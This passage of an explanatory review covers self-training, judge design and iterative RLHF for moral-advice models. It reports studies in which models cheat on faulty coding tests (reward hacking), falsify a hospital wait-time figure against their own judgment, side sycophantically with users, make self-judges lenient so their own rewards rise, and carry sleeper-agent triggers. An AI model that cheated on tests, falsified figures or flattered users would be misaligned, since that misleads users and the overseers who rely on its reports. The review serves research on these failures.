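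WildGuard, a safety classifier, then keeps refusals of harmful requests and helpful replies to harmless ones. The model writes one answer per attempt, so this is rejection sampling rather than best-of-n. As in deliberative alignment, the team deletes the rules before training. It also excludes the flawed openings from the loss, so the model learns only the correction. Each round fine-tunes the original model, and the resulting model generates the data for the next round. The team ran three rounds and reported its main results from the second.

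A different classifier, MD-Judge, scored the models on six sets of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. GPT-4.1-mini counted refusals of harmless requests. Only one version had the rules in its prompt during the test.

| Version | Safe answers to jailbreaks, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B | Safe answers to jailbreaks, Qwen3-14B | Harmless requests refused, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B | Harmless requests refused, Qwen3-14B |
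|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.9% | 20.8% | 12.9% | 6.0% |
| Original model with the rules in its prompt | 84.4% | 83.8% | 12.9% | 14.8% |
| Ordinary training on rule-guided answers | 81.1% | 87.4% | 11.6% | 14.0% |
| Full method, two rounds | 93.6% | 95.8% | 11.6% | 14.1% |

(For Qwen3-14B, the 95.8% and 14.8% are averages of the separate test scores, which don't match the averages printed beside them in the paper.)

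Most of the gain came from the guidance. On DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B, the full method raised safety by 71.7 percentage points, while showing the rules to the untrained model raised it by 62.5. Ordinary training preserved 59.2 of those points after the rules were removed.

The full method improved on ordinary training by about 12 points. This was a small part of the total gain, but it cut unsafe answers from 18.9% to 6.4%, removing two-thirds of the remaining failures. The improvement can't be attributed entirely to the second round, because the full method also included the flawed openings and the hints. Safety rose with each round in every version the team tried, and removing either the hints or the flawed openings lowered it. The paper plots these results without giving exact numbers, so the contribution of each part is uncertain.

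After training, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B refused slightly fewer harmless requests, while Qwen3-14B refused more than twice as many as before. Ordinary training produced almost the same refusal rates as the full method, so the extra steps probably didn't cause the increase. Removing the general rules raised the refusal rates to 15.9% and 18.7% without improving safety.

The team also fine-tuned both models on rule-guided reasoning from three more advanced models. On jailbreaks, these versions scored between 87% and 93%, no better than the models trained on their own reasoning, so a stronger teacher was unnecessary for this task.

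The hint works in *STAR-S* because the training data labels each request as harmful or harmless, so the team knows which decision is right. Nobody can label the expenses question that way. A developer who adapted the method for moral advice could keep the rules and the flawed openings, but would need to replace WildGuard with a judge that evaluates reasoning and use a hint that doesn't specify the verdict.

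### When the judge learns from the model's answers

In the methods described so far, the judge stayed fixed while the model changed. In iterative RLHF, developers repeatedly retrain the reward model on new comparisons of the current model's answers. This should keep the judge up to date, but Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that it can also create a harmful feedback loop.

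Gauthier and colleagues split the judge's score into true quality and error. Training uses only the combined score, so it pushes the model towards answers that the judge overrates, often of a kind that was rare in the judge's training data. The developer then retrains the judge on the model's new answers, but by the time this corrects one error, the model has started to exploit another. They call the resulting failure alignment collapse. In the expenses example, the judge might learn to penalise invented laws just as the model started to cite invented company policies.

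Their remedy, foresighted policy optimization, adjusts each answer's score for how training the judge on that answer would change later scores. The exact adjustment is too expensive to compute for a large model. A simpler version compares the judge's current score rₜ with its score before the last update, rₜ₋₁:

adjusted score = rₜ + γ(rₜ − rₜ₋₁),

where γ sets the strength of the adjustment. If retraining has just lowered an answer's score from 8 to 6, and γ is 1, the adjusted score is 4. The method treats the drop as a sign that the judge still overrates the answer.

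The evidence for collapse comes from small simulations in which the researchers knew the true quality of the answers. With a small neural network as the judge, the model first improved and then drifted away from the best answer, while the corrected method reached it. Simpler measures also worked. A larger judge largely eliminated the collapse, and keeping all past training data let the standard method come close to the best answer. The theory also assumes strong convexity, which did not hold at any of the 81 points the researchers checked in one simulation.

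They then ran 500 steps of best-of-8 fine-tuning on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. A frozen copy of a similar model stood in for human preferences, and another language model compared the final answers on TruthfulQA, a test of factual honesty. Leaving out ties, the version that used the stand-in's preferences to compute the correction beat standard training 63.2% of the time. The simpler version, which a developer could use in practice, won 54.6%, and 374 of its 817 comparisons were ties. These results modestly support the remedy, but they don't show that the Llama model had collapsed under standard training, because the comparisons didn't include the model from before training.

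Retraining the judge can also be a very slow way to correct a bias. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) followed a biased reward model through five rounds of iterative RLHF, restarting from the initial model each time. The bias quickly spread to nearly all the answers in the first three rounds. It was largely controlled only in the fifth, when the answers also improved more slowly. The new comparisons helped because both answers in most pairs now had the bias, so it no longer distinguished the preferred answer.

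### When to stop, refresh the judge or go back

A developer can limit the number of rounds in advance. If a test with many candidates shows that quality peaks at N, then k rounds of best-of-n should keep nᵏ at or below N. With a peak at 16, that allows two rounds of best-of-4 or four of best-of-2. This limit is cautious because each new model imitates the selected answers imperfectly, so the developer should also have people compare each new model's answers with the previous model's on new prompts, and stop when they no longer prefer the new ones. Two or three rounds is a sensible starting plan. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) found that the gains from most methods shrank after three rounds of RLHF.

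Before each round, the developer should repeat the recovery test on the current model's answers. If recovery has fallen, the judge needs new comparisons. Wolf and colleagues got the best results by retraining the judge on comparisons from all rounds. Using only the latest comparisons, or a sample that kept the total constant, worked less well, and averaging several rounds' judges had no clear advantage over using the newest. The new comparisons should include some answers from earlier models, because a fault that all current answers share can't show up when they are compared with each other. If the model acts as its own judge, each round of training also changes the judge, which is another reason to repeat the test.

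Training should start from the original model in every round, as in STaR and *STAR-S*. Wolf and colleagues found this the most robust choice over four rounds. When they continued from the latest model instead, it over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered. Averaging its weights with those of its starting point helped overall but didn't fix the worst runs. Their experiments used models with only 410 million parameters, and a larger reward model in place of people.

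A model retrained from its original weights can still learn the latest generator's errors. If the generator cites invented laws in the answers that are kept, the retrained model will learn to do the same. When a feature such as confident wording or a particular verdict becomes more common from round to round but the evaluators see no improvement, the developer should discard the affected answers, correct the judge, and sample again from the last generator without the problem.

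## When the model judges its own moral arguments

A developer who has no good outside judge can ask the generator to judge its own candidates. This requires no second model and few or no human ratings, but it can only help if the model is better at recognising good answers than at writing them, just as people often recognise a name they couldn't recall.

### The gap between writing and recognising

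*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) raised this question for language models by comparing how well a model answers with how well it can tell that its own answers are poor. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the difference exactly and call it the generation–verification gap. Let J(f) be the average quality of generator f's answers by the reference standard, and let f[w] be the distribution of answers that remains after judge g has filtered them. The gap is

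gap(f, g) = J(f[w]) − J(f).

In self-judging, f and g are the same model. Suppose 12.5% of the answers about the friend's expenses are good, and 40% of those that pass the model's own check are good. The gap is 27.5 percentage points, and the relative gap is 31%. On a single prompt, the relative gap equals the recovery of a pass/fail judge.

Song and colleagues had pretrained models write 128 answers to each question and check each answer once. In mathematics, almost no method of checking helped the smallest models. When models reasoned in writing before giving a score, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute. On trivia, the gap stayed below one percentage point at every size, presumably because a model can't check a fact it hasn't learned.

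More surprisingly, most models gained nothing on small sudoku puzzles, even though checking a finished sudoku is much easier than solving one. Only the largest models improved, such as a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model whose share of correct answers rose from 8.8% to about 26%. So a model may gain nothing on a task that is easy to check in principle if it hasn't learned to check it. When the team repeated the loop on mathematics, the gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds.

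Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish factual gaps, where a model recognises a fact it can't produce, from computational gaps, where checking a solution takes less work than finding it, and aesthetic gaps, which resemble a reader's ability to recognise great prose without being able to write it. They taught eight open models invented facts. The models could verify a fact before they could state it, but this gap usually closed once a model had seen the fact often enough. Song and colleagues may have found little gap on trivia because a factual gap exists only while a fact is half learned.

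The expenses question has parts of each kind. Whether the law obliges the user to report is a matter of fact, and a model can work out whether the steps of a plan fit together. Whether an answer gives the friendship its proper weight is closest to the aesthetic case, where Davidson and colleagues say that outputs are hard to measure objectively. This weighing is the most important part of the answer, and it is where a developer has the least evidence of a gap.

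### Acting against one's own judgment

In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tested whether models act on their own moral judgments. Each of 248 scenarios put the model in someone's position and asked it to choose an action. In a separate call, the model judged which action was right for that person. In one scenario, Dana works in a hospital office and has to enter the average emergency-room wait. The average is 38 minutes, but the hospital gets a bonus if it is below 30, and Dana's job depends on the bonus. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model, judged that Dana should enter the true figure. When put in Dana's position, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs.

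In the scenarios that passed the study's screening, this model took the action it had judged wrong about one time in five. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a similar gap, but Tulu 3, which another developer trained from the same pretrained Llama weights, had no detectable gap. Two other models also had none. Whether a model has the gap therefore seems to depend on its post-training, so a developer has to test their own model for it.

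Part of the difference arose because the models reasoned before judging but acted by giving a single letter. When they reasoned about the stakes before acting, their actions came closer to their judgments. However, reasoning also made OLMo-3 more likely to favour written rules in cases where following the rule harmed someone who wasn't present. A self-judge with this tendency might favour any answer about the friend that cites company policy, whether or not the policy is fair in this case.

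Other studies are less encouraging. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, found that models were not reliably better at choosing among their own answers than at producing them. *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality* (2024) proposes that models can follow an instruction such as "please do not be biased" without recognising what was wrong with their earlier output. *Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) concludes that moral self-correction is not innate.

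Those studies used older models, and *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* reports that recent ones identify and weigh moral considerations at least as well as human experts. But however skilled a model is, it gains nothing by judging its own moral answers if it judges them only as well as it writes them.

### Self-rewarding language models

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used one model to both write and judge answers. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 grading examples checked against human rankings. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored every answer three times on a five-point scale. The team averaged the scores, paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest, and trained the model on the pairs with DPO. The updated model then wrote and judged the next set of answers.

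After one round, GPT-4 preferred the new model's answers on 55.5% of prompts and the previous model's on 11.7%. A second round brought a similar improvement. The model also became a slightly better judge. Its agreement with human rankings of answer pairs rose from 78.7% to 81.7% over the two rounds, although it saw no new grading examples. The human-checked grading examples had helped far more, raising agreement from 65.1% to 78.7% before self-training began.

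Yuan and colleagues report that answers became more than twice as long, which may have influenced GPT-4's preferences, and that performance on mathematics and logic improved little. They did not evaluate safety. They also found that adding only the good answers to the training data didn't help, while training on preference pairs did, so their results don't support fine-tuning a model only on the answers it judges best.

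*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) gives theoretical guarantees for repeated self-rewarding, but its reward is the probability the model assigns to its own answer. Using this reward is a form of sharpening, so it helps on moral questions only if the more probable answers are also better.

Later experiments showed that self-judging can break down when training continues long enough. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) explains one cause. If the writer and judge share weights, training can raise the reward either by improving the answers or by making the judge more lenient. The judge can then end up approving nearly everything. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) rewarded models for agreeing with their own majority answer. On science questions, one model improved for a while and then collapsed towards a single output.

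*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports that accuracy fell sharply while the reward the model gave its own answers kept rising. Supplying the correct answer for as few as 1% of the prompts prevented this collapse. Moral prompts have no correct answers, but evaluators could rank the candidate answers for a small share of them, which might prevent a similar collapse.

### A tournament of moral arguments

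In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) at Google DeepMind tested how a model judges its own moral arguments. They expected that a model rewarded for arguing well would also learn to judge well.

For the training material, a large Gemma model extracted 185 dilemmas from four novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Pride and Prejudice*. It also wrote each dilemma in logical form, as a situation P and two duties, D₁ and D₂. A logic solver then checked that P was compatible with each duty separately but not with both together, which ruled out easy compromises. Of the 185 dilemmas, 156 passed. Each was posed under five ethical frameworks (Kantian ethics, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, care ethics and social contract theory), for a total of 780 prompts.

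The policy (the model being trained) was the small Gemma-4 4B. It wrote eight arguments for each prompt, then judged all 28 pairs in both orders, making 56 judgments. The judging instructions listed 15 aspects of argument quality, such as whether the premises support the conclusion and whether the argument answers likely objections. Only the overall preference counted towards the reward, and a preference that changed with the order counted as a tie.

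The team used these results to estimate a strength s for each argument, with

P(argument i beats argument j) = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(sᵢ) + ν e^(sⱼ)),

where ν is greater than 1 and leaves room for ties. If ν is 2, two equally strong arguments each win a third of the time and tie a third of the time. After subtracting a penalty for being longer than the other arguments in the group, the team compared each argument's reward with the average of the other seven. Training made above-average arguments more likely and below-average ones less likely. It applied this pressure only to the visible answers and left out the reasoning that preceded them.

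### Firmer verdicts on the user's terms

The team tested the model on three sets of moral questions it hadn't trained on. They also tested the original model with four well-chosen example answers in its prompt.

| Measure | Original model | After training | Original model with four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that flip when the options change places (ambiguous dilemmas) | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
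| Indirect or hedged replies to people seeking advice | 25.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Moral sycophancy | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Acceptance of the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Correct choice of a fable's moral | 56.5% | 53.4% | No comparable test |

Training more than halved the flips and made the advice much more direct. Moral sycophancy, which here means siding with whichever party tells the story, hardly changed. The model accepted users' framing slightly more often and matched fables to their morals slightly less often. If the user described the friend's false claims as "a few dinners that nobody will miss", a model like this might give a firm verdict without asking how much money was involved.

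The framing figures also show the weakness of a self-judge. Each model scored its own replies for this measure, and the original model flagged 5.2% of its replies. A larger Gemma model with 31 billion parameters flagged 54.3% of the same replies. It flagged 58.6% of the replies produced after training, also an increase, so the direction of the change is more reliable than either level. The sycophancy and fable results don't depend on a model's ratings.

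Four examples in the prompt made the original model more consistent than training did, and even randomly chosen examples reduced the flips to 4.3%. Consistency under reordering is therefore easy to obtain. Both kinds of example also made the model accept the user's framing much more often.

### Why good judging of arguments wasn't enough

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested the small model as a judge on 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments that crowdworkers had rated for quality. It agreed with the human ratings on 78.5% of the pairs it decided, close to the larger model's 80.4%. But it left 33.5% of the pairs undecided, compared with 10.7% for the larger model, mostly because its preference changed with the order of the two arguments.

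After training, the share of undecided pairs rose to 47.3%. On the pairs that the judge could decide both before and after training, it still agreed with people about 82% of the time. So training made the model's comparisons of other people's arguments less stable, even though it made the model's own verdicts more stable. The judge was also weakest on close pairs, choosing the argument that people slightly preferred 55% of the time, little better than chance. Eight arguments by one model for the same position may often be that close.

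Even a perfect judge of arguments could still reward the wrong verdict, because equally good arguments can support opposite conclusions, as in *MoReBench*. In the tournament, the prompt also specified which ethical framework to use, so the model could win by applying it convincingly without checking whether the result was acceptable. The logic solver confirmed that two duties conflicted but could not determine which mattered more.

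The reward did change the style of the answers. The policy used "must" and "should" much more often, by about one standard deviation, and used "because" and "though" less. Of the stylistic features that changed, these words of obligation were the most strongly linked to reward. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* calls a similar pattern "moral ventriloquism", meaning that a model acquires the language of mature moral reasoning without the reasoning itself. That study also found that some models gave justifications that did not match the actions they chose.

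De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that decisiveness and acceptance of the user's framing have a common cause. A model rewarded for reaching verdicts needs premises, and the easiest ones to use are those in the prompt. The training prompts presented each dilemma's facts as given, so they did little to encourage the model to question them. This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it directly.

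Two variations of the experiment gave similar results. One used invented dilemmas instead of literary ones, and the other also applied the reward to the model's reasoning. In both, the models kept the improvement in consistency but were more sycophantic than in the main version. The team trained only one size of model, once per version. They also never used a fixed outside judge, so the results don't show whether self-judging caused the sycophancy or whether any judge of argument quality would have.

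### What carries over to fine-tuning on winners

This was reinforcement learning, which differs from fine-tuning on the best of eight. The policy wrote new arguments at each of 48 steps, the judge changed along with it, and losing arguments affected training as well as winning ones. A single round of fine-tuning on winners would therefore probably change the style less, though repeated rounds could add to the change.

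The judge's preferences do carry over to best-of-8 selection. The team measured the link between style and reward within each group of eight arguments, the same candidates best-of-8 would choose from, so the winners would tend to contain more words of obligation than the average candidate. If the judge doesn't check the user's premises, there is also no reason to expect selection to favour answers that do.

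### Choosing labels that fit together

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, had more success with a different kind of self-judging. Their models labelled short moral claims as true or false, for example "It's polite to quit a job with no notice." The method, Internal Coherence Maximization, looks for the set of labels y that scores highest on

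Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims) − a penalty for contradictions,

where p is the probability that the pretrained model gives to label yᵢ for claim xᵢ. It starts with a few random labels and keeps changing them, usually accepting a change only if the score improves. A label survives if the others make it predictable. Calling A better than B and B better than A would count as a contradiction.

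On 2,024 claims from Norm Bank, a collection of crowdworkers' moral judgments, the labels matched the crowd's at least 81% of the time for all four models. The smallest Llama model had scored barely above chance when it judged each claim separately. Fine-tuning three of the models on their own labels worked slightly better than fine-tuning them on human labels. These results are good evidence that pretrained models contain a lot of usable information about common moral opinion.

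The method worked less well on questions that require weighing outcomes. On the everyday moral judgments in ETHICS, the smallest Llama model improved from 65% to 86%. On utilitarian comparisons, which ask which of two situations is more pleasant, it improved only from 52% to 60%. Alizadeh and colleagues think models are still poor at weighing trade-offs, and a good answer about the friend depends in large part on weighing them.

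They also used the method to train a reward model without human labels. Its accuracy on new claims was 71% to 75%, slightly below that of a reward model trained on human labels. Yet a chat model trained against it won 71.7% of comparisons with a chat model trained against the human-labelled version. This win rate is hard to explain given the reward models' accuracy, so the labelling results are stronger evidence.

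### A frozen copy as conscience

In *Emergent Alignment* (Kolář, 2026), the judge is a frozen copy of the model from before training. Kolář fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on a code-hacking task, a kind of training known to cause wider misbehaviour. Meanwhile, the frozen copy checked the model's answers against Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people. When it found an answer unethical, the method generated an ethical alternative and trained on the pair with DPO. The combined loss was

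L = L_task + 0.1 × L_DPO,

so the ethical correction had a small weight next to the main task. Because the copy never changes, training can't raise the model's score by making the judge more lenient.

A larger Qwen model then rated answers to 24 harmless questions for alignment. The average was 91 out of 100 with the frozen judge and 85 without correction, while performance on the hacking task was almost the same. Kolář found that the larger model scored some harmless answers 85 or 90 only because it disagreed with them, so the difference is hard to interpret.

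Training only on good examples failed here too, so this method needed the unethical answers. The judge also missed a sleeper agent, a model trained to misbehave only after a trigger, while it behaved normally. Once the trigger appeared, the judge detected the misbehaviour and the method corrected it.

Kolář replaced the Three Laws with three other standards, including the teachings of Jesus and the legal "reasonable person", and got almost the same results. This suggests the bad answers were bad by any ordinary standard. On the expenses question, though, the same judge could pick different answers under a standard that stresses forgiveness and one that stresses obeying the law.

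### Three different standards of success

The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they test the model's ability to recognise different things. Alizadeh and colleagues measure agreement with crowdworkers on short claims, and ETHICS excludes ambiguous cases, so the question about the friend might not have been included. Kolář tests whether a model can recognise clear misconduct, using another model's score as the standard. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues reward the better argument in a real conflict and then test whether the model resists a one-sided account, which is closest to what moral advice requires.

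People and models can also agree on a label for different reasons, as *Agreement Is Not Alignment* found. When asked whether an excuse released someone from a duty, people most often chose the reason that the excuse was irrelevant (37.9% of the time), while the leading models chose "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time. The models responded to the situation as a whole and often missed how the excuse related to the duty. A model that judges its own answers is unlikely to correct this.

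A developer can therefore trust self-judging more to remove clear misconduct than to choose between two thoughtful answers about the friend. Before using it for the harder task, the developer should give the model the same recovery test as any other judge. The prompts should include the same dispute told by each side, and accounts that omit or misstate an important fact. If the model picks answers that side with whoever is speaking, the developer needs a different judge, even if the model's picks are consistent.

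## What a model learns from kept answers besides their verdicts

A judge scores a few features of an answer, such as its verdict or the quality of its argument, but fine-tuning imitates the whole text. The loss is a sum with one term for each word,

−log p(y* | x) = −Σ log p(wₜ | x, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁),

where wₜ is the t-th word of the kept answer. If an answer about the friend's expenses has 400 words and the recommendation takes up 20 of them, 95% of the terms come from the reasoning, the tone and the examples. A judge that checks only the recommendation leaves all of that unexamined.

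Experiments in mathematics show that models also learn from the reasoning that leads to an answer. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that training on a stronger model's solutions can improve reasoning more than training on correct human solutions, even when the stronger model's final answers are wrong. Many of those solutions contain sound intermediate steps. *Hint Tuning* (2026) compared training on 1,000 solutions with training on only the 421 that reached the right answer. The filter mostly removed long, exploratory attempts at hard problems. The model trained on the full set learned to put more effort into harder problems, while the one trained on the filtered set largely didn't. Filtering answers by their verdicts can therefore remove useful reasoning, and it can also let harmful reasoning through.

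### Honest code that taught a model to cheat

In 2025, researchers built a training set in which every final answer was honest, and the model they trained on it cheated more often. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems with tests the code was supposed to pass. One test in each problem was wrong. For example, one expected the smallest of 10, 20 and 0 to be 20. The model could write correct code and fail that test, or cheat by adding a special case for it. A system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if it had to cheat, and it cheated 28% of the time.

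The researchers then used best-of-10 sampling to find honest answers and a language model judge to remove any remaining cheats. After they fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the result with the system prompt left in the training data, the model cheated less on new problems of the same kind. When they removed the prompt from the data, the model cheated significantly more than it had before training.

The kept answers included the model's reasoning, which suggests why. The model mentioned the tests in half of its reasoning traces, said it intended to pass them in 32%, and noted that one of them was wrong in 20%. On the problem with 10, 20 and 0, the model considered working around the faulty test and then wrote correct code. The judge was right to pass this answer, but without the system prompt, the answer became an example of a model thinking about satisfying faulty tests when nobody has asked it to.

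The earlier formula for how kept answers push on a model needs another term here. Let g(y) again be the direction that makes answer y more likely, now for a prompt without the guidance, and let p be the share of guided answers that pass. Then

average g over kept answers = average g over all guided answers + (1 − p) × (average g over kept answers − average g over rejected answers).

If the guidance stays in the prompt, the first term is zero at the start of training, so only the filter changes the model. If the developer removes the guidance, the first term also moves the model towards every change the guidance made to the answers. When 28% of answers cheat, the filter's effect is only 28% of the difference between honest and cheating answers, so the effect of removing the guidance can be larger. The same effect helped Anthropic when the deleted instructions were to be honest and give careful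 reasons.

The effect depended on how often the model cheated before training. The researchers trained other OpenAI models on the same honest answers without the prompt. GPT-4o cheated more afterwards, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already cheated often, cheated less. For those two, the honest endings probably had more effect than the added talk about tests. Still, every model cheated more after training without the prompt than after training with it.

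### Objections to the coding experiment

Other researchers questioned whether the training set was free of cheating, since a language model had judged it. The team replied that the set had only 146 answers and that they had checked it by hand, removing two or three cheats the judge had missed. They had also seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, where the model picked one of two programs and no judge was needed.

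Another objection was that filtering may have changed the mix of problems. If cheating is easier on some problems than on others, the filter leaves a larger share of those where it is harder, and on these a model may talk about cheating without doing it. The team answered that with ten tries per problem, they could often find an honest answer even where cheating was common. That reduces the change in the mix but doesn't necessarily eliminate it.

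A third critic disputed the comparison behind the most striking claim, that honest answers without the prompt produced nearly as much cheating as dishonest answers with it. Leaving the prompt in teaches a model to cheat when told to, so dishonest answers with the prompt are a weak benchmark. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't affect the finding that cheating rose above its original level.

The most useful next experiment would be to train on the code alone. If cheating still rose, something in the code itself would be causing the increase. The researchers agreed that it would be valuable but hadn't run it. They had found their result only in this one coding task and its multiple-choice version, and they didn't think it explained why leading models cheat on tests today.

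To get varied candidates for moral advice, a developer might tell the generator to make the strongest case for protecting the friend. Some answers might work through ways to keep the manager from finding out, reject them, and recommend that the friend own up. A judge that scores only the verdict would keep these answers. If the developer then deletes the instruction and trains on them, the model would learn to start by thinking about concealment.

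### Traits in data that never mentions them

Removing suspicious passages may not be enough, because a model can pick up traits from text with no visible connection to them, which is called subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, describe and repeat the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues. A system prompt tells a model, the teacher, that it loves a certain animal. The teacher then continues sequences of random numbers, and a filter removes anything that isn't a properly formatted list of numbers. A student, which starts as the same model without the prompt, trains on 10,000 of these lists. A control student trains on lists from an unprompted teacher. When asked for its favourite animal, the first student often names the teacher's.

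Van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed the effect in a Qwen model and found it was larger for politicians than for animals. After training on numbers from a teacher prompted to love Donald Trump, the Qwen student named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. A simple classifier could barely tell a prompted teacher's numbers from the control's, scoring 0.53 where 0.5 is chance, so developers can't rely on filtering to remove the signal. But the effect was weaker in a Gemma model and almost absent in a Ministral model, and the student's preference for some animals fell.

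*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. A prompt such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's internal activations in a roughly constant direction, which slightly changes the numbers the teacher writes. A student trained on those numbers can imitate them most easily by learning the same shift, so it also starts talking about cats. When Blank and colleagues removed this direction from the teacher's activations while it wrote, nearly all the effect disappeared. When a prompt's influence couldn't be reduced to one such direction, the student didn't pick it up.

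This also explains why the student and teacher usually have to share a base model. The direction that represents cats in a model affects the numbers it writes in ways specific to that model. Adding an OLMo model's own direction for a trait made the OLMo model worse at predicting the numbers that a Qwen model with the same trait wrote.

The effect is also fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trace it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. The effect was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the prompt it had trained with, but in only 12.9% with an empty prompt, close to the original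 model's 8.9%. Blank and colleagues likewise found subliminal learning only with low-rank training.

### Which traits survive when the student is the generator

In self-training without guidance, the student already has all of the generator's traits, so the important question is which ones the filter leaves in place. Google DeepMind's experiment with Gemini suggests that a trait can survive filtering if it appears in much of the model's writing.

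A model can pick up new traits more easily when its training answers were generated with guidance that was then removed. The generator is then a prompted copy of the student, as in the subliminal learning experiments. By Blank and colleagues' account, guidance that sets a general attitude, such as suspicion of employers, should pass on its side effects more easily than a detailed procedure for weighing evidence. Nobody has tested this on moral advice. More complex behaviour can also pass to a model this way, even through data that looks harmless. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), models trained only on numbers from a manipulated copy tried to cheat in 58.3% of test episodes, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

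The judge can be another source of hidden traits, even though it writes none of the training text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small Llama and Qwen models write lists of invented syllables or numbers. The judge was a copy of the same model with a preference for one animal. It scored each list by the probability it assigned to the text, and reinforcement learning made the higher-scoring lists more likely. They compared each trained model with an otherwise identical one whose judge preferred a different animal.

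They tested 46 combinations of student, judge, type of text and pair of animals. In 17 of them, the student's preference moved reliably towards its own judge's animal. The shifts were small. A typical one, 0.035 on their scale, changes the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7%. The researchers sampled answers in twelve of the combinations. The animal that students named changed in only two of these, and both changes could be due to chance.

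In one control, replacing the judge's scores with ranks didn't detectably change the transfer, so the order of the candidates, which is all that best-of-n uses, is enough to carry the trait. In another, the transfer disappeared when the model was trained on the average of the two judges' scores, which removes the difference between the judges. A single round of selection would presumably have a much smaller effect than 80 steps of reinforcement learning, each with new samples.

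The researchers also used judges instructed to favor rude, harsh or persuasive answers, and again the students wrote only syllables or numbers. The students' preferences shifted at some point in seven of twelve combinations, and their answers changed in four. Some shifts went against the judge's instructions, so their direction is hard to predict from those instructions alone.

Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge was a different model from the student, even a larger one from the same family. This gives developers another reason to choose an outside judge over a copy of the generator. An outside judge doesn't protect against visible biases, such as a preference for confident wording.

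### When the kept answers lean to one side

Opinions are easier to measure than hidden traces, and the balance of opinions among the kept answers can change during training. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used American survey questions on which two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. They trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 11 mixtures of the groups' answers, ranging from entirely one group's to entirely the other's. Only half the questions appeared in training, each in 25 rewordings.

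The table gives some results for a Llama model after ordinary fine-tuning, on questions that the training had covered. The last column leaves out answers that matched neither group.

| Groups | First group's share of the training answers | First group's share of the model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats and Republicans | 40% | 26% |
| Democrats and Republicans | 60% | 72% |
| College graduates and people with at most a high school education | 40% | 23% |
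| College graduates and people with at most a high school education | 80% | 97% |
| Evangelical Protestants and everyone else | 10% | 6% |
| Evangelical Protestants and everyone else | 60% | 71% |

In each case the model leaned further than its training data did. Part of the reason is that Liu and colleagues counted only the model's most probable answer, so a model that had learned exactly a 60:40 split on a question would always be recorded as giving the majority's answer. When they used the full probabilities instead, the amplification was smaller, especially after ordinary fine-tuning, but it didn't disappear. It also persisted when they trained all the weights and when they added five times as many general knowledge questions to the training data.

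On questions outside the training data, the models moved towards the more common side but generally leaned towards it less than the training mixture did. Reasoning before answering reduced the effect on covered questions too, so the models' answers roughly matched the mixture.

"Values" may be too strong a word for what these models learned. When the researchers reversed the order of the answer options, the models' leaning usually reversed too, which suggests they had partly learned to choose certain option numbers. The experiment is better evidence that fine-tuning can exaggerate an imbalance than that it gives a model a coherent political outlook.

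The same doubt applies to the finding that these leanings pass to other models. Liu and colleagues trained smaller models on answers from pairs of teacher models with opposite leanings. The questions covered common sense, general knowledge and mathematics. The teachers in each pair differed by an average of 62.8 percentage points on the covered opinion questions. Their students differed by 1.5 to 5.6 points, depending on the model, although the training data contained no opinion questions. Students from other model families also picked up the leanings, unlike in most subliminal learning. On the common-sense questions, some teachers strongly favoured one option number, and students could have copied this habit. But the leanings also passed through answers marked with letters and through written solutions, so option numbers can't be the whole explanation.

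A judge that favours one side of a contested question creates this kind of imbalance. Suppose half of the candidate answers about the friend recommend reporting him, and the judge's preference raises that share to 60% among the kept answers, which multiplies the odds by 1.5. If the trained model matches the 60% share, the same judge raises it to 69% in the next round. If training exaggerates the imbalance as it did for the political parties, the model recommends reporting 72% of the time, and the share among the next round's kept answers rises to 79%. When answers give their reasoning before the recommendation, the shares should stay closer to those in the first case.

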